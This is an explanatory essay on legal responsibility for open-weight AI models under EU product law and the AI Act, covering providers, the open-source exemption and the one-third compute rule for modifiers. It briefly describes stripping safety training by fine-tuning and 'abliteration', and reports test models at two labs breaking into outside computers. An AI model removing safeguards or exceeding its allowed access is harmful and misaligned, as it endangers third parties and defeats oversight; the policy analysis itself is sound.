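# Who is responsible for an open-weight AI model that nobody formally places on the market

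## How open weights pass from hand to hand, and why the law looks for a seller

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Examples include Alibaba's Qwen models, DeepSeek's models and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The developer may keep the training data and the code private. People who download the weights can run the model, change it and upload the changed version, usually without telling the developer.

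Product safety and product liability laws mostly put duties on whoever places a product on the market. In EU law, that means first supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. An open-weight model can reach the person it harms without any such supply, or through several people who can each say someone else is responsible. Lawmakers, courts and scholars disagree about whom to hold responsible in these cases. The candidates are the original developer, the people who modified the model, the company that built a product on it, a foundation that supports it and the site that hosts it, though the law may also leave nobody responsible.

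### What a download hands over

A language model consists of a fixed set of calculations and the billions of numbers, called weights, used in them. During training, the developer repeatedly runs text through the model, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. When training stops, the weights are an ordinary file. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, has about 28 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 56 gigabytes. Rounding each weight to four bits, a process called quantization, reduces the file to about a quarter of that size, which fits on a good gaming computer.

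Anyone who has the file can run the model without an account with the developer or a connection to it. With a closed model, every request passes through the company's servers, so the company can log or filter requests and suspend customers. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that nobody can monitor an open model centrally, and that users can easily disable any filter the developer ships alongside it. Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse or warn, changes the weights, so its effects are copied with the file, although further training can remove them.

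In fine-tuning, a person takes the released weights and trains them further on a small set of new examples, often a few thousand, at a tiny fraction of the original cost. Many people train only an adapter, a small file of changes that loads on top of the original. According to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026), a fine-tuner doesn't need to know how the base model was built, and its builders need not know that the fine-tuning is happening or what it is for. So one of them may know about a hazard that the other never learns of.

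Merging takes even less work. Two models with the same architecture have their weights in matching positions, so a person can simply average them:

w_new = α·w_A + (1 − α)·w_B, with α between 0 and 1.

If both models descend from the same base, w_0, another recipe adds together what each fine-tune changed:

w_new = w_0 + (w_A − w_0) + (w_B − w_0).

Neither recipe needs training data, and the person using one can learn how the resulting model will behave only by testing it. Casper and colleagues list merging and quantization among the changes that can impair a model's safety, although research has concentrated on fine-tuning.

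Some modifiers (anyone who changes a released model and uses or passes on the result) deliberately remove the model's safety training. One technique, called abliteration, compares a model's internal activity on requests it refuses with its activity on requests it answers, then edits the weights to suppress the difference. These versions are popular. In late October 2026, the trending list on Hugging Face's *Models* page included an abliterated build of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash with 27,100 downloads, eleven days after DeepSeek last updated the original. An "uncensored" build of Qwen3.8-27B had 1.73 million downloads, compared with 7.52 million for Alibaba's own release.

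### How many variants there are, and how many have a known parent

A host is a website that stores weights uploaded by others and lets people download them. Hugging Face, an American company, runs the best-known one. That October page listed 3,192,960 models. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, counted about 100,000 new model records on the site for 2022 and 1.15 million for 2025.

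Variants account for a large share of the growth. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, gives 151,448 models derived from Qwen, with roughly 180 to 210 more appearing each day, and 82,506 derived from Google's models. By the start of December the Qwen figure had passed 170,000, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). The third-largest source of derivatives was Unsloth, a community account that repackages other developers' models in compressed or ready-to-tune form. Someone who traces a model back to Unsloth has therefore found an intermediary and must go back at least one more step to reach the original developer.

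*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 7% of model downloads to models that had gone through two or more rounds of derivation. The financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, summarizes Hugging Face's finding that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. Of 2.96 million repositories, 1.5% is about 44,000. A legal duty on every uploader would mostly burden people whose files are rarely downloaded. A duty that applied only above a certain number of downloads could exempt most of them and still cover nearly all use.

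Origin is harder to establish than volume because it depends on what the uploader declares. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* explains that a person who uploads a fine-tune, adapter, quantized version or merge "can specify" the base model, but many do not. Librarian Bots' *Base model explorer*, a tool for browsing model lineages, found base-model information for 37.61% of about 889,000 models. That snapshot is old. Some of the remaining models were also presumably trained from scratch, so the share with an undeclared parent is lower than the figure suggests.

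The rest of the documentation is patchy too. Erfan and colleagues ran an automatic documentation tool over 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. It found a licence for 73% of them, training datasets for 39%, technical limitations for 17% and a safety-risk assessment for 10%. The tool may have missed some information, because it found no statement of intended use for any of the models, which is hard to believe. But researchers using other methods describe the same problem. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a mapping of 1.82 million models in which 96% had at least one critical metadata field missing or wrong. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) reports that a very large share of models derive from a small set of base architectures, without consistent versioning or lineage tracking.

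Technical analysis can fill in some of this. Casper and colleagues describe methods that reconstruct a model's family tree from the weights alone, and statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. Such methods could show that a file descends from Qwen even if its uploader hasn't disclosed this, but they cannot identify the uploader.

### One chain, and a variant without a company

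Suppose a lab trains a language model and publishes the weights free of charge, with a page describing its tests and known limits. A user known only by a screen name downloads the model, fine-tunes it until the safety training is gone, and uploads the result. A second user merges that version with a model tuned to give chatty household advice, and uploads the merged model. A small company likes how the merged model writes and builds it into a paid app for questions about cleaning and home repair. This makes the company an integrator, meaning that it offers others a product with the model inside. A customer asks the app how to clear a blocked drain, follows the answer, mixes two products that together give off chlorine gas, and goes to hospital with damaged lungs. The lab's original model would have warned against the mixture.

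Everyone upstream of the customer can offer a defence. The lab's model was safe on this question when it was released. The first user sold nothing and may have openly labelled the file "uncensored". The second user never touched the safety training. The company trained no model, and the host only stored files. If all the versions are still online, an expert can work out which step removed the warning by putting the customer's question to each in turn. If the second user has deleted the merge, the company's copy may be the only identifiable one left.

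In the variant, a private person downloads the merge, runs it at home, and uses it to break into a stranger's computer and wipe the files. That person has clearly done wrong and would owe compensation almost anywhere, if the stranger could identify them. The stranger bought nothing and agreed to no terms, and no business was involved between the upload of the merge and the damage.

Attackers are already using open models in this way. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's advisory body on computer security, described "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorized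 access to closed models. The agency did not separate the two, so its warning does not show how much of the rise depends on open weights. It also said that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The legal question is more pressing because open models catch up quickly. Leading open models reach scores similar to those of closed ones two to five months later, according to 凤凰网's account of Hugging Face's autumn report.

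### Why product law wants one seller

In 1944 the Supreme Court of California ruled for Gloria Escola, a waitress whose hand was badly cut when a Coca-Cola bottle exploded in it. The majority relied on negligence. Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but wanted a simpler rule that made manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not anyone could prove carelessness. He reasoned that manufacturers, unlike the public, can anticipate some hazards and guard against the recurrence of others. They can also insure themselves and spread the cost over everyone who buys the product. The same court adopted this kind of strict liability in 1963, and Traynor's reasoning still explains much of product law in the United States and Europe.

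The argument depends on one person having several powers at once. The maker of a kettle can test it before it ships, document how it works and what it must not be used for, print a warning, and recall the kettles if they start to catch fire. The sale is a convenient moment to make somebody responsible for all this, because the product is finished and about to leave the maker's control, and there is usually a name on the box. The sale price can also cover the cost of testing and insurance.

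Most of these assumptions fail for free weights. The weights have no price, and they are not a finished product, since the next person may alter them. The lab keeps only some of a seller's powers.

A lab that releases open weights can still examine its own model as thoroughly as it likes beforehand, and can fine-tune it maliciously to see what happens. It cannot test the particular merge that a stranger will make a year later. The lab can also document the model, but it controls only the original page, and each later uploader decides whether to copy, rewrite or omit that documentation. To warn users, the lab can post a notice on the model's page and write to downloaders if it made them register first, but it has no list of the people who got the model from somebody else's upload.

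A developer can hardly recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluation found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million monthly downloads on Hugging Face when they wrote. Taking down the developer's own page helps somewhat by making a model harder to get, but existing copies keep working.

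Other people in the chain hold some of what the lab has lost.

| Power | The lab | Each modifier | The company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Its own model, before release | Its own version, before upload | The merge, inside the finished app |
| Document | Training, tests and known limits | The changes, if anyone kept a record | The app, and whatever the uploaders disclosed |
| Warn | A notice on the model page, and a message to any registered downloaders | A notice on the model page | A message to every customer |
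| Recall | Can remove its page, but not the copies | Can remove its page, but not the copies | Can switch the app off or replace the model |

The company comes closest to the kettle maker, since it charges a price, knows its customers and can withdraw what it sells. Wang and colleagues argue for regulating uses and impacts, because a rule about a general-purpose model has to ignore the details that make a particular use dangerous. Their argument is persuasive for the drain-cleaning app, where the company knew the model would be advising people about chemicals and the lab did not. It is less useful in the case of the stranger with the wiped computer, because only the attacker chose that use, and a rule against it would only repeat the criminal law. Wang and colleagues also want regulators to look at the whole chain of risk around a use and strengthen whatever limits harm along it. In the variant,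 limiting harm would depend mostly on such measures.

### Duties beforehand, compensation afterwards

The debate involves two kinds of legal obligation, which can fall on different people. A regulatory duty requires something in advance, such as testing or documentation. A public authority enforces it, typically with fines or a ban on sales, and can act even if nobody has been harmed. Civil liability is an obligation to compensate someone after harm, and the injured person enforces it in court. Under strict liability, that person does not have to prove carelessness but must still prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between them.

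If the law had required the lab to test how its model behaves after tampering, and the lab had skipped the test, an authority could have fined it before the customer was hurt, but the fine would not have paid the customer's hospital bill. The company might have met every regulatory duty and still owe the customer damages. A law can therefore exempt someone who publishes a model for free from regulatory duties but leave them open to a lawsuit, or do the reverse. Saying that a law "exempts open source" is therefore unclear unless one specifies whether the exemption covers regulatory duties or liability for damages.

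Regulation and liability also differ in timing, which matters when nobody can recall the product. A regulatory duty before release applies while the lab still has full control of the weights. Liability can influence the lab at that stage only through the prospect of a later judgment, and the lab will respond to that prospect only if it expects a claimant to find it and has something to lose.

Responsibility can fail in two ways that need different remedies. Sometimes the law defines "provider" or "manufacturer" so that nobody in the chain fits, perhaps because everyone acted outside any business. A legislature can repair that by changing the definition. At other times somebody does fit the definition but cannot be found or made to pay. The first modifier is known only by a screen name, and the second may be a student with no savings or insurance. The lab may be in a country whose courts will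 not enforce a foreign judgment. That is a practical worry because, by 华尔街见闻's account of the summer report, most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American organizations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones.

Research on AI supply chains covers companies better than it covers people like these modifiers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) presents a public dataset of about 9,700 actors and the links between them, built partly because responsibility and liability fragment when many organizations build a system together. The dataset's unit of analysis is the organization, so it leaves out a hobbyist with a popular upload.

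A wider definition of "manufacturer" does not help an injured customer collect from a defendant who cannot be identified or cannot pay. If a legislature extended the term to everyone who uploads a modified model, the customer could sue two more people, but one is anonymous and the other has no money. To recover anything, the customer would need the host to have verified their identities, or an insurer or another solvent party in the chain to pay in their place.

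## When publishing weights counts as placing a model on the EU market

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and be integrated into many systems. The Act has no rule on compensation, so for the customer hurt by the drain-cleaning advice, it determines only who, if anyone, had to document or test the model beforehand.

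### The definitions, and the condition they share

Article 3(3) of the EU AI Act defines a provider as a person, company, public authority or other body that develops a general-purpose model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, even free of charge. Article 3(9) defines placing on the market as first making the model available in the EU, and Article 3(10) limits making available to supply "in the course of a commercial activity", paid or unpaid (European Commission, *Article 3*). Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists direct download among the ways of placing a model on the market.

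The European Commission, which enforces these rules through its AI Office, applied the definitions to hosting sites in July 2025. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer who uploads a general-purpose model to a repository run by someone else is the model's provider. The first upload of the model to a public repository for direct download on the EU market counts as placing it on the market. A hosting site such as Hugging Face therefore does not become a model's provider by storing it.

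Neither example mentions commercial activity, but the examples cannot remove that condition from the Act. The Commission says they should be read in line with Articles 3(9) and 3(10) and assessed case by case. It also acknowledges that its guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. This makes it hard to argue from the examples alone that anyone who develops and uploads a large enough model is a provider.

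Publishing weights for free can still be a commercial activity, even if the model earns no income. The Act exempts providers of certain free, unmonetised models from some of their duties, and they would not need that exemption if giving a model away always fell outside commercial activity.

For the cases in between, the Commission refers to its Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules. Commercial activity there means supply in a business-related context, and the relevant signs include how regular the supply is and what the supplier intends. Occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists normally fall outside it. (The Cyber Resilience Act, a later EU law on product cybersecurity, has more detailed tests for ordinary software.)

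Size matters too. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. For a standard language model, a common approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens,

where a token is a word or part of a word. A model with 7 billion weights crosses the line after about 2.4 trillion tokens.

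### A company, a university, a consortium, a hobbyist and a leak

A company such as Alibaba that publishes free weights under its own name is the provider. It releases models regularly, as part of its business, and a popular free model can bring customers to its paid services. The lab at the start of the drain-cleaning chain is also a provider if its model is large enough.

It is harder to say whether a university group places a model on the market. Its legal form does not exempt it, since public bodies can be providers. It can argue that publishing weights alongside a scientific paper is not a commercial activity, and the way the European Commission set the 10^23 FLOP threshold suggests some sympathy for that view. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) notes that the Commission's draft had set the threshold at 10^22. In a footnote to the final version, the Commission explains that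 several of its smaller reference models came from academic groups or research non-profits, and that it considered them unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. But it responded by raising the threshold rather than by declaring academic publication non-commercial, so it remains unclear whether a university that publishes the weights of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP places it on the market.

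Two research exceptions in the Act are narrower than they seem. Article 3(63) leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". Whether publication ends that exception depends on whether the publication was commercial, which is disputed. Article 2(6) excludes models made solely for scientific research and development. A group that publishes under a licence allowing any business to use the model will have difficulty showing that it made the model solely for that purpose. Most likely, a group with no business interest in the release is not a provider, while one that sells access or support is.

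The Commission usually treats a consortium's coordinator as the provider, although the consortium itself may be the provider. This rule stops members from shifting responsibility to one another. It suits a funded project with a lead institution and a signed agreement, but works poorly for volunteers who have no coordinator or common assets. A consortium must also meet the commercial-activity condition, and the guidelines do not address what happens if only one member has a business reason for the release.

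The pseudonymous hobbyist can be a provider in principle, because the definition includes natural persons. Using a screen name probably doesn't change this, though it makes the person harder for authorities to contact. In practice, few hobbyists train a model of this size from scratch. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a realistic rate for one Nvidia H100 chip, 10^23 FLOP takes about 69,000 chip-hours, or roughly $140,000 at $2 an hour. Hobbyists mostly modify other people's models, and the Commission generally counts a modifier as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The two users in the example chain fall far below that threshold, and neither acted as part of a business. Someone who sells early access to new fine-tunes every month would be acting as a business but would still fall below the compute threshold.

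A leaked model may have no provider, because the definition requires the same party to develop the model, or have it developed, and to supply it. Suppose a company trains a model and keeps it for internal experiments, but a thief posts the weights. The company is not the provider because it did not supply the model, and the thief is not the provider because he neither developed it nor had it developed. A business that later builds the stolen weights into an app becomes the provider of that system, but not clearly of the model.

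If the company had already offered the model through an app or a paid interface, it was the provider before the weights were stolen. According to the European Commission, internal use can also make a company the provider if it relies on the model for processes essential to a service it sells. If the model is also in the Act's "systemic risk" category, which covers the most capable models, the provider must report the theft as a serious incident.

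How far the Act applies before release came into dispute in 2026, after models being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' computers. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a legal commentary, argues that the definitions together leave unreleased research models largely outside the Act. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the same doubt, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about the Act's reach. The Commission can point out that a developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold, which can happen before training ends. This argument is strongest when the developer intends to release the model, and weak when it never planned to.

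### A developer that shuts out the EU

Under the guidelines, a model also counts as placed on the EU market if its developer first supplies it outside the EU to another company, which builds it into a system and sells that system in the EU. The original developer is then the model's provider. The developer can avoid this by excluding "in a clear and unequivocal way" the model's distribution and use in the EU, including its integration into systems meant for the EU. If it does, the other company becomes the model's provider when it brings the system to the EU market.

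If the lab in the chain had done this and the app company had taken the lab's model directly, the company would have needed a copyright policy and a summary of the training data for a model it did not train. Under the rule, the authorities can find someone responsible, but that company may not have the information or any way to get it, so a careful company would choose another model.

Some developers have tried to exclude the EU through their licences. Tencent's licence for HunyuanVideo, a video model released in December 2024, does not apply in the European Union. Meta's terms for Llama 4 (2025) withheld the rights to its multimodal models from people domiciled in the EU and companies based there, but not from end users of products containing those models. An American company could therefore still build Llama 4 into a product and sell it in France, so Meta's exclusion does not meet the Commission's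 formula, though Tencent's comes closer.

Even a complete exclusion may not be enough, because the rule is premised on the first supply taking place outside the EU. If a public download page doesn't block European visitors, the upload looks like the Commission's example of placing a model on the market through a repository. The developer can reply that it gave Europeans no right to use the file, and that EU market-surveillance law treats online offers for sale as reaching the EU only if they target customers there. The Commission does not address whether a licence term is enough. Under the current guidelines, a licence term alone is a weak basis for escaping the duties if anyone can download the model, and blocking European downloads as well would make the developer's case much stronger. The block stops working once somebody re-uploads the weights elsewhere, though the developer could still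 point to it as evidence of its intention.

A licence that excludes Europeans is not free and open-source under the Act. If the exclusion fails to keep the model off the EU market, the developer would therefore owe the full set of duties, without the exemption described below. Under an ordinary open licence, the developer of a smaller model would usually owe only two duties, both about copyright. Excluding Europeans makes most sense for developers of systemic-risk models, which cannot qualify for the exemption anyway.

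For the rule to apply, there must also be an integrator. If a private person in Europe downloads an excluded model and runs it at home, nobody replaces the developer as provider. In the variant with the wiped computer, there would be no provider under the Act, and a person using AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes is not a "deployer" with duties of their own.

### The open-source exemption

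A model qualifies for the exemption if its licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it, and if its weights, architecture and usage information are public. The model must also not be a systemic-risk model, and its provider must not monetise it.

| Duty | Exempt open-source model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | No | Yes |
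| Documentation for companies that integrate the model | No | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is outside the EU | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | Yes |

The last row is not part of the exemption. A closed model below the systemic-risk threshold has no such duties either.

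The exemption drops the documentation duties because publishing a model makes its structure and use visible. It keeps the copyright duties because, the European Commission reasons, published weights reveal little about what data a developer used or whether it respected copyright. To qualify, a provider must still publish usage information that describes at least the model's capabilities, limitations and types of input and output, and how to integrate it. Erfan and colleagues found that few model pages on Hugging Face state technical limitations. Most of those uploaders were probably never providers, but a provider whose page omits limitations would not qualify.

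Many so-called open licences fail the test. A model does not qualify if its licence bans commercial use or requires a separate licence above a certain number of users. The licence may include proportionate safety restrictions, such as a ban on uses that pose a significant risk to public security.

A model loses the exemption if its provider monetises it, even if the weights are free to download. The Commission's examples of monetisation include free academic use combined with paid commercial use, compulsory support contracts, and hosting the model only on the provider's own site with paid advertising. A company can still give away the weights and sell optional support or a premium version. The official reasons for the exemption, innovation and transparency, do not explain this condition very well, since charging for a model does not make it less transparent. A better explanation is that the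 Act avoids imposing paperwork costs on people who earn nothing from a model, whereas a business could afford them.

Requiring personal data in return for access counts as monetisation unless the data serve only the model's security and bring no commercial gain. This is awkward for safety, because a lab that collects email addresses solely to warn people about a newly found danger has a good case for keeping the exemption, but risks losing it if it also sends them product news.

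Systemic-risk models never qualify for the exemption, because openness may replace some documentation but not tests for dangerous capabilities or measures against them. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP of training compute, and the Commission can designate smaller models with an equivalent impact. The Act has no parameter test like the one in Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), a commentary on Chinese developers that treats every leading Chinese model with at least 70 billion parameters as a systemic-risk model. By the formula above, a standard model with 70 billion parameters reaches 10^25 FLOP only after training on about 24 trillion tokens, and one with 28 billion, the size of Qwen3.8-27B, after about 60 trillion.

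A separate rule covers AI systems, which are complete applications rather than models. The Act's chapter on *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* excludes systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, involve a prohibited practice or are subject to the transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot. This exclusion does not cover the paid drain-cleaning app.

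Of the duties the exemption removes, appointing an EU representative matters most in practice for foreign developers. A provider outside the EU must normally appoint one before placing a model on the market, which gives the AI Office a contact in Europe. A Chinese or American developer of an exempt model is still a provider and still owes the two copyright duties, but the AI Office has to pursue it abroad. This hardly matters for a multinational with a European subsidiary, but a small lab with no European assets could ignore a fine with few consequences.

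European companies already rely on such developers. Huxiu reports that Siemens is building Qwen into its product-management software. Hodge (2026) reports in *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* that regulators worry companies may be unknowingly taking on significant risk through open-source software that relies on Chinese AI.

### Enforcement since August 2026

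The duties on model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a provider to reduce risks or recall a model from the market, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, a few days too late to qualify for the extra time.

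The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that some developers of the most advanced models received questions about security and more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. The second group included developers that had not published a training-data summary. She did not name the recipients.

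Open-weight developers may well be among the 30, since the exemption still leaves them responsible for copyright. But neither Euractiv nor Mätzler reports a request about a particular open-weight model. The security questions also fit closed models better. The Commission asked how developers prevent theft of a model and monitor its use after release, but a developer that has published its weights no longer needs to protect them from theft and can't monitor most users.

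The cases furthest along concern closed models. Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026) reports that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December 2026 over the break-ins during testing. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It can expect to achieve more by pursuing one large company than hundreds of little-known uploaders. Outsiders can push it towards other cases, because anyone may now file a complaint and integrators have their own channel (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

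A 2026 law known as the AI Omnibus amended the Act, postponing the rules for certain high-risk systems to December 2027 and for high-risk systems inside regulated products to August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). 高 adds that the law banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown, from 2 December 2026. Neither account mentions a change to the definition of provider, the commercial-activity condition or the open-source exemption, which matter most here. The Commission has committed to reviewing its guidelines as soon as practical experience makes it necessary. Its undated web page on them, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, mentions no revision.

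### What the exemption does for safety

The exemption lets a small lab release weights without a compliance department, and safety researchers can then test those weights without asking permission. If open publication required the full paperwork, some developers would stop releasing weights and others would release them anonymously, leaving integrators with less information than they have now.

The exemption mainly disadvantages integrators and authorities. A company that builds on an exempt model cannot insist on the documentation that a closed provider would owe it, and the AI Office cannot count on test results being on file when something goes wrong. The remaining duties protect copyright holders, and complying with them would not have given the app company any information about chlorine gas.

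Removing the exemption would not have helped the customer much either. The lab would have documented a model that did warn against the mixture, but the two people who removed the warning and passed the model on would still have had no obligations. For models below 10^25 FLOP, the Act does not require anyone to test how easily others can remove the safety training, whether the weights are open or closed. This omission is a larger gap than the paperwork the exemption removes, and it matters more for open weights because outsiders have the whole model to work on.

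## Community fine-tunes and the EU one-third compute rule

In the drain-cleaning chain, two users altered the lab's model, one by fine-tuning and the other by merging. Whether EU law treats either of them as the provider of a new model depends mainly on how much compute each used.

### The rule and its fallback figures

The AI Act recognises that people can turn an existing model into a new one by modifying it, but it has no test for when that has happened. The European Commission supplied one in its July 2025 guidelines. A modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator of such a change, the Commission uses training compute:

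compute used for the modification > 1/3 × compute used to train the original model.

Someone who modifies a model using more than a third of the original's training compute is a provider only if they also meet the rest of the definition, including supplying the model in the course of a commercial activity.

The threshold applies only to outsiders because, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, further training by the original provider or on its behalf never creates a new model. When a customer fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's paid interface, it can be unclear which of them modified it, and the Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights. With an open-weight model, the person who downloaded the weights plainly controls them.

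Some developers don't publish their training compute. A modifier who cannot be expected to know the figure, and cannot estimate it, uses a fixed threshold instead:

- one third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22, for an ordinary general-purpose model;
- one third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, for a model with systemic risk.

Most models in each category took more compute to train than the figure listed for that category, so the fallback threshold is usually stricter than the real one. A modifier therefore gains nothing by not knowing how much compute the original model took.

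A modifier who becomes a provider has duties only for the modification. They must document what they changed, and their copyright policy and training-data summary need to cover only the data they added. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, unless the open-source exemption applies. The duties are not limited in this way for someone who makes such a large change to a systemic-risk model. The Commission presumes that the new version also poses systemic risk, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full set of safety duties. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large change would affect the risk.

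### The arithmetic for a fine-tune and a merge

Take a model with 70 billion weights (parameters) that a lab trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens, the training took

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

and the threshold for a modifier is a third of that, 2.1 × 10^24. A community fine-tune on 20 million tokens takes

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^6) ≈ 8.4 × 10^18 FLOP,

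which is 250,000 times less than the threshold. At the chip speed and price assumed earlier for the H100, the fine-tune needs about six chip-hours and costs $12. Reaching the threshold would take about 1.5 million chip-hours and cost $2.9 million.

The number of parameters appears in both calculations and cancels out, so in effect a modifier who retrains the whole model becomes a provider by using more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did, which here means more than 5 trillion. The Commission chose a relative threshold partly because the same extra data takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed limit would have caught people who modify large models before those who modify small ones.

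Averaging two models takes two multiplications and one addition per weight, or about 2.1 × 10^11 operations for a model of this size.

| Change to the 70-billion-parameter model | Compute (FLOP) | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on 5 trillion tokens | 2.1 × 10^24 | Equal |
| Fine-tune on 20 million tokens | 8.4 × 10^18 | 250,000 times less |
| Fine-tune on ten examples of 500 tokens | 2.1 × 10^15 | A billion times less |
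| Average with a second model | 2.1 × 10^11 | Ten trillion times less |

The community fine-tune would fall below even the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Reaching that threshold would require fine-tuning this model on about 79 billion tokens, roughly 4,000 times as many as the community fine-tune used.

To decide whether a merged model poses systemic risk, the Commission counts the compute used to train all the weights combined in it. Merging two models trained separately with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each would therefore produce a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, above the systemic-risk threshold. The guidelines do not specify whether the person merging them must also count the second model's training as compute "used for the modification". If so, that person would be far above the one-third threshold. The better reading is probably that they need not count it, because they spent none of that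 compute themselves. Counting it would also count the base model's training twice in most community merges, which combine fine-tunes of the same base.

### Many small changes in a row

The guidelines compare one modifier's compute with the original model's and have no rule for adding up the compute of several modifiers. Suppose four companies train a model further, one after another, each using 20% of the compute used to train the base model. Together they add 80%, yet none exceeds a third. If "the original model" means the version each company started from, the fourth company adds only 12.5%.

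The Commission's April 2025 draft would have partly closed this gap. It included a second trigger, described in Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*, for cases where the cumulative compute used to train and modify a model exceeded 10^25 FLOP. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, welcomed this trigger because it would stop developers from escaping the systemic-risk duties by splitting the work among several companies. The final rule on modifiers omits the trigger.

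As a result, a model can cross the systemic-risk threshold without anyone taking on the duties that come with it. If a lab trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25. The lab's model stayed below the threshold, and the second company used only 22% of the original compute, which is less than one third. The Commission could still argue that the company had significantly changed the model's systemic risk, since one third is only an indicator. But the Commission left less room for that argument in its public explanation of the guidelines, where it says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third.

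Adding up the compute of successive fine-tunes would make no difference for hobbyists. Reaching the threshold would take 250,000 fine-tunes of the size above, and the first one could already remove the safety training.

### A clear line that does not track danger

The rule's strength is that modifiers can apply it before they rent any chips, using a compute estimate that needs to be accurate only to within 30%. California's legislature also set a compute threshold for fine-tunes in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. If every modifier counted as a provider, Qwen derivatives alone would add around 200 providers a day, assuming their uploaders were acting commercially, and the AI Office could not supervise them.

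A compute threshold also suits some of the duties it triggers. A summary of training data, for example, is much more useful when someone has added trillions of tokens than when they have added a few thousand examples.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the one-third threshold, and it expects the number to grow. Growth is plausible among well-funded companies. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that training after the initial run may have accounted for 40% of the compute behind OpenAI's o1 model. This would equal two thirds of the compute used in the initial run, so a company that further trained someone else's open base model on that scale would be well over the threshold.

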